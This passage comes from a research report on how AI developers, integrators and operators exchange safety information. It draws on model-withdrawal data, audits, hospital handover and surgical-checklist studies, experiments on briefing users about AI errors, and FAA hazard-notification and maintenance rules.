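The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, integrators can obtain information when developers depend on their business. Wan and colleagues also class Amazon as selling mainly to businesses, but it scored only 39.

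The index covers public information about the companies' main models in May 2025, and newer models have since replaced many of them. A laboratory may tell a large customer more in private, and Abridge tested GPT-5.5 as a launch partner. Scores also depend heavily on the method. *AI Transparency Atlas* put xAI among the best companies, at about 80%, while the index gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. The atlas used AI models for scoring, gave extra weight to safety topics and assessed a later xAI model.

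### Notices that a model will be withdrawn

When a developer shuts down a model it hosts, software that depends on the model stops working properly unless the integrator has switched to another. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google publishes the earliest date on which it might withdraw a model.

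To see whether integrators act on these notices, Kim searched GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for changes that replaced a withdrawn model. Of the 5,139 changes that matched an official notice, 3,933 were made after the model had been shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 for false matches, and Kim used their judgements to estimate that 82% of the genuine changes came after the shutdown. The checkers classed 40% of the late changes in their sample as repairs to a product in use, so roughly a third of all changes probably followed a breakdown. Many of the others were planned updates or tidying up.

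| Model or service | Days of notice | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim concludes that longer notice leads to earlier action. The evidence depends heavily on the Assistants API, a set of tools for building AI assistants and the only case with a firm one-year notice. Leaving it required rewriting code, not just changing a model's name, which Kim acknowledges may have encouraged people to plan. Among the other cases, late shares were 59% to 97% for notices of about six months and 79% to 98% for notices of two to four months, so the ranges overlap. A year's notice may help a great deal, but these figures give little reason to expect much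 from extending notice from two months to six.

Some notices never reached the right person. Laboratories email the account that set up access to the model, and that account may belong to a contractor who has since left. Several programmers learned that a model had been withdrawn only when they saw an error message. Kim suggests also adding a warning to the model's responses, so that the software using the model receives it too.

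In about 8% of the genuine changes that the checkers examined, the product had masked the failure. One dog-breed identification program returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A medical tool that failed in the same way could put every patient in the same risk group, and staff might take a while to notice. Few programmers seem to have tested the replacement systematically, since only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests.

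Projects that had already been through a withdrawal were no more likely to act before the next deadline. Among 85 projects that went through at least two withdrawals, the share of late repairs was 73% both the first time and afterwards, although the later repairs came sooner after the shutdown. Popular projects were no more likely to meet the deadline than obscure ones. Suppliers of medical or industrial systems may well be more careful, but their code is rarely public, so this method would miss most of them.

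*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that mature open-source projects still widely adopt models with known vulnerabilities, despite available security advisories. It suggests that the programmers integrating these models may put performance or convenience first, or may not know enough about the risks.

### Loss of access without notice

A developer cannot warn customers about a shutdown it does not know is coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order that reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models had launched three days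 earlier. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but said the order gave no details. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that customers went without the models for almost three weeks, until the government lifted the controls.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and few customers can have come to depend on the new models in three days, so most could presumably go back to what they had used before. The same order would have been much more serious if hospitals had been using the model for a year. Neither a promise of 60 days' notice nor a duty to consult integrators would have helped, because Anthropic had no time for either.

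Developers can also cut off a single customer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a report that Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form. Anthropic could have warned Belo, which was not possible for the customers who lost Fable 5. In both cases, the integrator needed a fallback that it had already tested.

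### Reports sent back to developers

Developers often know little about how people use their models. IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from business customers about how much those customers use their models and for what. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on the seven indicators for monitoring after release, which include procedures for reporting faults and incidents.

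Someone who finds a fault in an AI product often contacts the company that sells it, which may not have built the model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 48% of model providers ran programmes for receiving reports of AI vulnerabilities, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. It recommends that vendors either run such a programme and forward relevant reports to the model's developer, or say which models they use and where to report problems with them.

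These programmes mainly cover security. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports about discriminatory, toxic or misleading output, although such problems made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents. A clinician whose software gives misleading advice may therefore be unable to report it through a vulnerability programme. Vendors may handle such complaints through ordinary customer support, so the figures probably overstate how many reports go unaddressed. But support staff still have to pass those complaints on to the developer.

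### Audits of how the parts work together

A system integration audit examines how a model works with other components, people and systems. In a review published in August 2026, Davis and colleagues looked for such audits in AI research. They began with 4,259 documents, including 1,443 duplicates, and kept 58. Of these, 38 proposed or outlined an approach rather than applying an existing one. They searched in November 2024, so the review misses more recent work.

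Davis and colleagues identify three places where an auditor can look for problems:

- **Between components of one AI system.** An auditor might check whether transferring patients' records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that affect its output.
- **Between an AI system and its surroundings.** An auditor might study how doctors use the model's recommendations when deciding which patients to treat first.
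- **Between two or more AI systems.** An auditor might check how a commercial language model's summaries of patients' records affect a second model that predicts their risk.

All three could matter in one hospital. Even if the records transfer correctly and the doctors use the predictions sensibly, the language model might leave out a detail that the second model needs. The company that built the second model could find the omission by testing the two models together, but would need the language model's developer to explain why it happened and whether an update would change it.

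Auditors rarely get that kind of cooperation. Nearly three-quarters of the audits used an internal approach, and only 15 of the 58 documents discussed involving outside vendors directly. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's dependence on outside partners for data and models limited what the auditors could examine. When one AI system relied on another, auditors usually assessed the developer's model and the integrator's product separately. This pattern would be expected under Conway's law, since the audits stop at the same company boundaries as communication between the companies.

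Davis and colleagues answer the usual objection about trade secrets with the example of medical devices, where an international audit programme gives regulators full access to the systems they inspect. They also compare AI with aerospace, where independent auditors work to established standards. Fewer than 5% of the documents in their review referred to such a standard or a certification.

One audit of AI for radiology reported that a radiologist and a data scientist needed to sit together for hours and read every case the AI got wrong. The radiologist can say which mistakes would harm a patient, and the data scientist can look for what the mistakes have in common. This closer cooperation takes up much of two experts' time, but it combines knowledge that neither a model card nor a fault report would contain.

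The review covers mainly academic publications, so it includes little about audits that companies carry out and keep private. It also doesn't establish that such audits prevent accidents, and neither the surveys nor Kim's study of withdrawals traced poor communication to an injury. A study designed to do this would need to be very large. If replacing a model late doubled a medical product's yearly chance of a serious accident from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a researcher who followed 100 late replacements for a year would have about an 82% chance of seeing no serious accident. Errors and near misses are much more common, so researchers can learn more from counting those.

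## Experiments on handovers, checklists and briefing users about AI errors

Hospital staff make errors often enough that researchers can count them before and after a change in how staff communicate. The largest such studies examined patient handovers between shifts and a checklist for surgical teams. Other experiments tell people where an AI system tends to be wrong and measure whether they then use it better. None of these studies tested consultation between an AI developer, an integrator and an operator, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

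### The I-PASS handover

A doctor who takes over a ward in the evening depends on what the departing doctor passes on. I-PASS is a format for that conversation, and its letters stand for five parts:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary: what has happened so far and what the current plan is.
- Action list: what the incoming doctor has to do.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
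- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points.

The departing doctor might say that a child with asthma is stable but needs a check at midnight, and that the night doctor should call intensive care if the child's breathing gets worse. The night doctor then repeats the plan, so that the departing doctor can correct any mistakes or omissions before leaving.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced the I-PASS handover format on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. To learn it, residents (doctors still in specialist training) attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play session and had a computer module to study alone. Senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign with posters to keep the practice going.

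The study compared six months before the change with six months after it, at the same time of year in each hospital. Nurses looked for errors in patients' records, incident reports and surveys of residents. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm caused by an error, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

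No hospital kept its old handovers for comparison, so something else might have caused the improvement. But the rate of harm that did not come from errors, which better handovers should not affect, barely changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100), so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. The measurements were imperfect because the nurses knew which period they were in and the two doctors initially agreed on only about 70% of incidents. Much of the effect also came from two hospitals that started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions, over twice the rate of any other, and without them the fall would have been 13%.

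Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Medication errors, the most common kind, hardly changed. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern among surgical patients in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Eight of nine measures of handover quality were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. Those outcomes have many causes besides a bad handover, so the study may have had little chance of detecting a benefit. Together, the two studies suggest that people can fairly reliably learn to communicate better, but that this reduces errors only where missing information was causing them.

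The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, already required a standard approach to handovers, according to PSNet (2014), a patient safety website run by the US government. From 2010 the body that accredits residents' training also required formal teaching on handovers. Yet when the study began, none of the nine hospitals, most of them American, had a standard handover programme, and only 60% of residents said they had received any training in handovers. That figure rose to 99% after the study's own training.

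### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Studies of the checklist come closest, of all the studies in this section, to testing coordination between separate groups with a common goal, because surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses have different training and duties but treat the same patient.

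In 2009 Haynes and colleagues published a study of eight hospitals around the world that had adopted the checklist. The share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. After these results, the UK's National Patient Safety Agency told all hospitals in England and Wales to introduce the checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*.

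From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist, so a hospital that ignored it would have had to publish a poor figure. This makes Ontario the closest available test of mandatory communication. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the checklist was introduced with a three-month period starting three months after.

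The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily have been chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out a benefit as large as the one in 2009, but not a smaller one. If the checklist caused the whole fall of 0.06 percentage points, it prevented about 64 deaths among the 106,370 patients operated on in the later period.

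**Form-filling**, where a team can tick every box without anyone listening, is the explanation with the most serious implications for a duty to consult. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals always reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The hospitals supplied these figures themselves, typically through a coordinator who judged whether each team had completed the checklist. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health was sceptical of the figures in an editorial published with the study and excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

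Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death were much lower than before for patients whose teams completed it, but no lower for patients whose teams completed only part of it. Urbach and colleagues think differences between patients probably account for much of this result. For example, a team rushing to save a bleeding patient may skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway. The result therefore supports the form-filling explanation less strongly than it might seem. Ontario's data contain no measure of how well teams used the checklist, so form-filling there is plausible but unproven.

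**Low baseline risk** in Ontario is another possible explanation. Patients in the 2009 study were about twice as likely to die as patients in Ontario, so there may have been more deaths to prevent. But the checklist seems to have helped high-risk patients in Ontario no more than other patients there.

| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 study, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 47% |
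| Ontario, all operations | 0.71% | 0.65% | 8% |
| Ontario, patients admitted to hospital | 1.71% | 1.58% | 8% |
| Ontario, emergency operations | 4.51% | 4.12% | 9% |

If low risk were the main reason for Ontario's result, the relative fall should have been much larger in emergency operations. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* also reports that the odds of death fell by almost 30% at a Chilean hospital with good standards of care after it adopted the checklist.

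**Poor implementation** might also explain the difference. Ontario did not require team training, and most of the other studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive training or used a much longer one. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, and those that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late. Training does not guarantee fewer deaths. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which surgical teams received training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery halved, but the death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%.

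Some critics said that three months was too soon to judge a change in how people work, though Urbach and colleagues found similar results when they compared longer periods. Longwoods, a Canadian health publisher, carried a response from people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada. They knew the programme well but had a stake in its success. They were "troubled by the methodology" and worried that the study would harm patients by discouraging use of the checklist.

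The 2009 study may have overstated the benefit. Its hospitals knew they were taking part in research, and people often work more carefully when they are being watched. Hospitals that see an improvement are also more likely to publish their results. The Ontario study had the same before-and-after design, but it covered nearly every hospital in the province, so its results could not come only from hospitals that had improved.

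Later evidence from Scotland is more encouraging. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals between 2000 and 2014. Deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6% in relative terms after hospitals introduced the checklist. The death rate had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, and fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it. Patients who did not have surgery saw no such improvement, and they provide a better comparison than the Ontario study had. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the checklist's own contribution is unknown.

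Scotland's experience suggests that a whole country can adopt structured communication and see fewer deaths, though Ontario's gives reason to distrust completed forms as a measure of that communication. A regulator that counted signed consultation records would not learn whether an operator had raised a problem or the developer had dealt with it. It would learn more by sitting in on a few meetings or asking the operator's staff afterwards what they had understood.

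### Telling people where an AI system errs

*Implementation of AI in oncology*, a 2026 review, found that most projects gave end users minimal or no formal training. In one case, trainee surgeons watched a one-minute video. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a British study, reports that the AI's vendor gave 22 mammogram readers more preparation, with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed both the AI's decision and the right answer. The study did not test whether this briefing helped.

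Even experts need some protection from AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a simulated AI gave the right advice, and 46% when its advice was wrong.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an early test of warnings about specific errors. The researchers recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with a warning whenever the AI was unreliable on that kind of item. The warning might be that the AI was right only 20% of the time on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to include eight mistakes in 30 items, seven of them on the kinds of item the warnings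 covered.

On the reviews and the birds, people who had both the AI and the warnings did significantly better than people working alone, but on the satellite images they did not. Adding warnings to the AI's answers did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy on any of the tasks. The warnings helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without the AI, and the warnings prevented this.

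The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they covered. Each review was either real or fake, so when the AI was right only 20% of the time, people could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer, but evidently most did not realize this. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the warnings did not make clear what to do. This is a reason to include an instruction in the warning, as in the better version of the chest-scan notice.

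Later in 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested lessons that people took before they started work, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, and another was to answer exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date. Everyone read a card, similar to a model card, that described the AI's training data and its accuracy on different kinds of item. One group also took the lessons. In each lesson, they tried an example and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then saw a description of similar examples and how accurate people and the AI were on them.

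| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and the card | People with the AI, the card and the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 78.5% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Exam questions | 52.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 74.4% |

On the traffic lights, people who had only the card did no better with the AI than without it, while the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. This suggests that documentation works better when people also practise using the information in it. However, people given a rival set of lessons, based on a different way of finding the AI's weak points, reached 80.4%. That is close enough that it is unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the lessons and how much from practice. On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. GPT-3.5's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, and Mozannar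 and colleagues suspect that people already knew from these when to be careful.

Accuracy may also be an unfair measure of a briefing, because someone can know that an AI is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions, taught them the model's strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail. But the study had no control group, used the same questions both times, and recruited doctoral students in the researchers' own field and their friends. The lessons also made predictions worse in some exam subjects. For machine learning questions, correct predictions fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because people applied a warning to questions it did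 not fit.

Many errors may not fit any pattern that people can learn. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a user who had learned to recognise that type would still have had no warning of most of its errors. If this holds for newer models, briefing users about errors will become harder as models improve, and users will need other ways to catch errors, such as checking a sample of the model's answers.

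Experiments confirm that it is hard to get people to rely on AI only when they should. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance from GPT-5-mini made people more accurate when the AI was right but gave them no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an experiment with 577 people, found that those who saw the AI make more errors used it less. This is an improvement only if they stop using it for the tasks it does badly, and general disclaimers are unlikely to help them tell which tasks those are. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of warnings in finance and medicine, notes that users may stop noticing a standard disclaimer, or may trust the system more because it seems honest.

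### Training at West Point

Longer training might succeed where a short briefing does not. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

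Cadets learn about AI and military decision-making, but the researchers did not assign anyone to this training at random. People who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways that affect the results. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people, and the cadets took part in 2025. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, so the cadets may have needed the advice less. The cadets followed wrong advice less often even after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the study cannot establish that training was the reason.

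The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" (8.5% of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). The public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is often good judgement in real life, but in the experiment the researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct, so the well-tested adviser was no more reliable. Users who have learned to ask about testing may therefore be easier to mislead with an unfounded claim about it, like AECL's 2,700 hours.

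### From hospital wards to companies bound by contract

I-PASS dealt with information that people forgot to pass on or failed to understand. Two doctors on the same ward share an employer and patients, and neither gains by keeping quiet about a sick child. A developer may also lose money by giving a warning, and a better conversation format does little to change that. The hospital studies are therefore better evidence about warnings that recipients do not understand than about warnings that companies do not send.

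Doctors also get far more practice. A resident hands over patients several times a week and can improve with feedback, whereas a developer and an integrator might discuss a major change a few times a year, with different people each time. However, developers and integrators have days to prepare, while a doctor has minutes. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that it is still unclear how well the format lasts among more experienced doctors, let alone engineers and lawyers. The 23% fall in errors does not indicate what companies could expect. The habit of having the recipient repeat the message probably transfers better, since it takes little effort and does not depend on anything specific to medicine.

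Companies are probably more likely than Ontario's surgical teams to treat a checklist as paperwork. The surgical teams may have done so even with a patient in front of them. An integrator that wants to release a product on time has a commercial reason to get a consultation form signed quickly, and a supplier that depends on the integrator's business has a reason to sign it. The checklist studies did not test the effect of these commercial pressures.

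The AI experiments involve the right kind of information, but the researchers had no product to sell and already knew where the AI was wrong, whereas real developers have to find the errors first. The experiments also tested what was in effect one-way notification with some teaching added, because a participant who noticed a new kind of mistake had no way to get a warning changed.

A developer could test consultation directly the next time it withdraws a model. It would send every integrator the usual notice and invite a random half to a call before fixing the withdrawal date. On the call, integrators would explain what the change will mean for their product, and the developer would answer their concerns. Kim's study of withdrawn models estimated that 82% of replacements came after the shutdown. If the calls reduced this to 60%, a trial with about 75 integrators in each group would have roughly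 an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could also compare how many errors the two groups' updated products made in their first month.

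## Existing duties to inform and consult in safety-critical industries, and their record

Companies in several industries have had to exchange safety information for years. Some rules require only notification, others require consultation, and a few prevent a company from proceeding until it meets a condition. US aviation has all three kinds, and its regulator has explained its reasoning at length.

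### Telling whoever can fix a hazard

A safety management system is a company's formal procedures for finding hazards and controlling their risks. A 2015 rule requires US airlines to have one. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extends the requirement to charter operators, air tour companies and American makers of complete aircraft, engines and propellers. It also creates a duty to warn (14 CFR 5.57). If a company with such a system identifies a hazard in the operating environment, it must notify any "interfacing person" that, to the best of its knowledge, could address the hazard or reduce the risk. Interfacing persons are usually other companies.

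Congress ordered the extension to manufacturers in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. It wanted feedback from operators and pilots to show whether the manufacturer's "operational assumptions made during design and certification remain valid".

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Part 21 Type and Production Certificate Holders* (2024), guidance for manufacturers, reduces the duty to three steps. The company asks whether an outside organisation could deal with the hazard. If so, it asks whether that organisation contributes to the safety of the company's own products or services. If it does, the company sends it a notice. A recipient that is also required to have a safety management system must investigate, and may then have to notify somebody else.

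In the guidance's main example, a pilot reports that the flight management system, the computer that guides an aircraft along its route, turned the aircraft the wrong way during an approach. The crew corrected the turn in daylight and clear weather. But high ground surrounds the airport, so the airline decides that the same fault at night could cause a crash. It notifies the aircraft's manufacturer, which investigates and notifies the system's supplier. The airline and the manufacturer have then done everything that section 5.57 requires.

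The airline's sample notice gives the aircraft's model and serial number, the approach and the point where the turn went wrong. It does not mention the high ground or the danger at night, which were the airline's reasons for treating the turn as a hazard, so the supplier could easily take the problem for a minor navigation error. The supplier is not required to have a safety management system, so the rule does not oblige it to investigate, although other FAA rules may require it to report serious defects.

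The duty does not extend to other operators with the same equipment. FAA officials describe an air ambulance company that investigates a helicopter's near-collision with the ground. The company finds that the audible terrain warnings sometimes fade until the crew can barely hear them. It checks the wiring, calls the helicopter's manufacturer, and learns that a previous owner had added the warning system. The company must then find and notify the maker of that system, but it need not tell other helicopter operators that use the same model, because they contribute nothing to the safety of its own flights.

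Manufacturers have a similar exemption for their customers, who do not typically count as interfacing persons under FAA guidance. An airline that found a broken bearing on an MD-11 would have to tell Boeing, but section 5.57 would not ordinarily require Boeing to tell UPS. Boeing would still have to report certain failures to the FAA, and the FAA could still issue an airworthiness directive, but both channels existed before the UPS crash. The wording of the rule might support a broader reading, since an airline that inspects an aircraft surely contributes to its safety. If AI regulators copied the narrower reading, a hospital would have to warn its software supplier, and the supplier would have to warn the model's developer, but nobody would have to warn other hospitals using the same software.

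### Industry's objections on secrecy

Many companies supported the idea of sharing information about hazards but objected to the terms. According to the FAA, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association complained that the proposal didn't explain how to handle proprietary data, and that sending technical details to a foreign supplier might break export law. Other commenters pointed out that a recipient could publish a notice or give it to another regulator, and that lawsuits between companies might follow. The Cargo Airline Association feared that a formal duty would discourage voluntary reporting. GE Aerospace noted that whoever finds a hazard may not know who can fix it.

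The FAA replied that a company only has to describe the hazard. It can leave out how it discovered the problem, which crew was involved and what it has done in response, and it can ask the recipient to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The FAA reasoned that if nobody could understand the hazard without confidential details, the company that holds those details is probably best able to fix it, and so would not need to tell anyone. The agency admitted that it cannot stop a private recipient from publishing a notice.

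This reasoning applies better to a faulty warning system than to an AI model. A developer might know that its training data included few scans from one older type of machine, and regard the sources of that data as a trade secret. The developer may be the only company that can retrain the model, but until it does, only the hospitals can stop using the model on those machines. The permission to leave out risk controls also has a drawback, since a temporary fix that works for one operator may be what another needs.

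Some comments did change the rule. The FAA had wanted each company to keep a list of all its interfacing organisations, but dropped this after manufacturers objected that the list would change constantly. The agency estimated that a large company's list could have included thousands of organisations, most of which would never be involved in a hazard. The final rule is stricter than the proposal about how companies handle notices. The proposal would have required companies to have a way of receiving notices, but not explicitly to act on them. Under the final section 5.57, companies must notify interfacing organisations of hazards and investigate the notices they receive, but they do not have to reply to the notifier.

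Companies must keep their communications about hazard notices for at least 24 months. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, warned that this might be too short to reveal trends. The MD-11 bearings failed ten times over two decades, which supports its concern. The FAA answered that companies must keep the results of their risk assessments for as long as the resulting safety measures remain relevant. As with its other regulations, the FAA can fine a company that breaks the rule or act against its certificate. Existing manufacturers have until 28 May 2027 to put their full systems in place, so it is too early to judge the results.

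### Disclosing safety-critical information to the regulator

The 2020 law also told the FAA to make manufacturers of large aircraft disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The agency's proposal, in the Federal Register (2024) for 25 January, covers five kinds of information:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can control the aircraft or change its path or speed without a command from the crew
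- the same details for the autopilot and the automatic throttle
- any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome
- any poor handling quality that would break the rules if software did not correct it
- safety assessments of these automatic systems, and of any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

Boeing would have had to explain MCAS under such a rule, because the system moved the 737 MAX's stabiliser without a command from the pilots. Telling one of its own employees who was authorised to act for the FAA would not have been enough, because the law requires the information to go to the agency itself.

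Under the proposal, a manufacturer would submit a plan for certifying its aircraft, with dates for reviewing the design, and keep the plan up to date after the FAA agreed to it. Manufacturers of aircraft already in service would have 90 days to submit any relevant information they had not yet disclosed. After that, they would have to report new discoveries.

The FAA has not finished the disclosure rule that Congress asked for almost six years ago. In the meantime it has relied on interim guidance, beginning with *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2023). That notice expired in November 2024, and the FAA did not issue a second until March 2025. A third, issued on 24 March 2026, is still listed as active. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on 15 September, shows no final rule on disclosure.

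Manufacturers worry about having to report every idea that an engineer tries out, so in its current notice the FAA asks them to report a design change once they are more likely than not to adopt it. The notice does not have the force of law. It covers changes that could affect an assumption behind the certification, including one about pilots' behaviour or training. Boeing's simulator test of a pilot's response to MCAS would seem to qualify.

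The agency expects the rule to cost very little, because manufacturers already submit most of this information in some form. If so, the main change would be labeling it as safety-critical. The label could help FAA engineers find the important pages among thousands, but airlines and pilots would still depend on the FAA or the manufacturer to pass the information on.

### Agreeing on an aircraft's upkeep

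Airlines have a much larger role when the industry decides how to maintain a new aircraft. The usual method is called MSG-3, after the third version of the Maintenance Steering Group's procedure. It replaced MSG-2 in 1980 and, as the FAA explains, analyses what the aircraft has to do instead of going through its components one at a time. The work proceeds as follows:

1. A steering committee from the industry appoints working groups of specialists, as described in *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)*.
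2. Each group lists the functions of the equipment it is studying, the ways each function could fail and what would happen next.
3. For each failure, the group asks whether the crew would notice it in normal operation and whether it could endanger the aircraft.
4. The group chooses a task to prevent or find the failure, such as lubrication, inspection or replacement, and decides how often mechanics should do it.
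5. The steering committee accepts the tasks, the manufacturer writes the report and the FAA approves it.
6. Each airline uses the report to develop its own maintenance programme, which its regulator must also approve.

According to the FAA's *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards* (2024), the manufacturer contributes knowledge of the design, the airlines contribute knowledge of operations and maintenance, and the regulators contribute knowledge of the rules under which the aircraft will fly. If a maintenance task addresses a failure that would endanger the aircraft, an airline may not later delete it from its programme. The manufacturer must also be able to show the FAA, on a finished aircraft if asked, that mechanics can do the task as written.

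MSG-3 consultation leads to a report that the FAA has to approve before the first aircraft is delivered, because US law requires the manufacturer to supply complete maintenance instructions on delivery. A manufacturer may use another method, but then cannot describe the result as the product of a maintenance review board. Airlines have a good reason to take part, because they will pay for every inspection on the list. This incentive is also a weakness, because manufacturers want to sell aircraft that are cheap to maintain. Both sides therefore gain from longer gaps between inspections, and the regulator may be the only party with a reason to argue for shorter ones.

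The method also depends on airlines being willing to send people. The FAA offers a reduced version of the process for smaller and simpler aircraft, whose operators are often hard to recruit. Makers of the smallest aircraft may set the tasks themselves, but they should have a system for collecting operators' reports on failures and on whether the tasks are adequate. A developer whose model runs in thousands of small clinics would have the same difficulty filling a working group.

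Maintenance intervals agreed before an aircraft is delivered can later be extended. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after the threads failed in a nut that helped to control the stabiliser. The NTSB (2003) attributed the failure to insufficient lubrication. The airline had extended the intervals between lubrications and between the checks that would have revealed the wear, and the FAA had approved both extensions. *Anacapa Island, California* recommends a review of maintenance intervals to ensure that they take account of the original designers' assumptions. Those assumptions should have been part of each decision to extend, which would have meant consulting the manufacturer again.

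The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of US industry and government, later arranged a review of the whole maintenance process. CAST's *Gap Analysis of Existing Airplane Maintenance Process* records that the reviewers reported nine gaps in April 2011. MSG-3 had been in use for three decades by then, with regular revisions, so an AI equivalent may well need several attempts.

### Contracts between carmakers and suppliers

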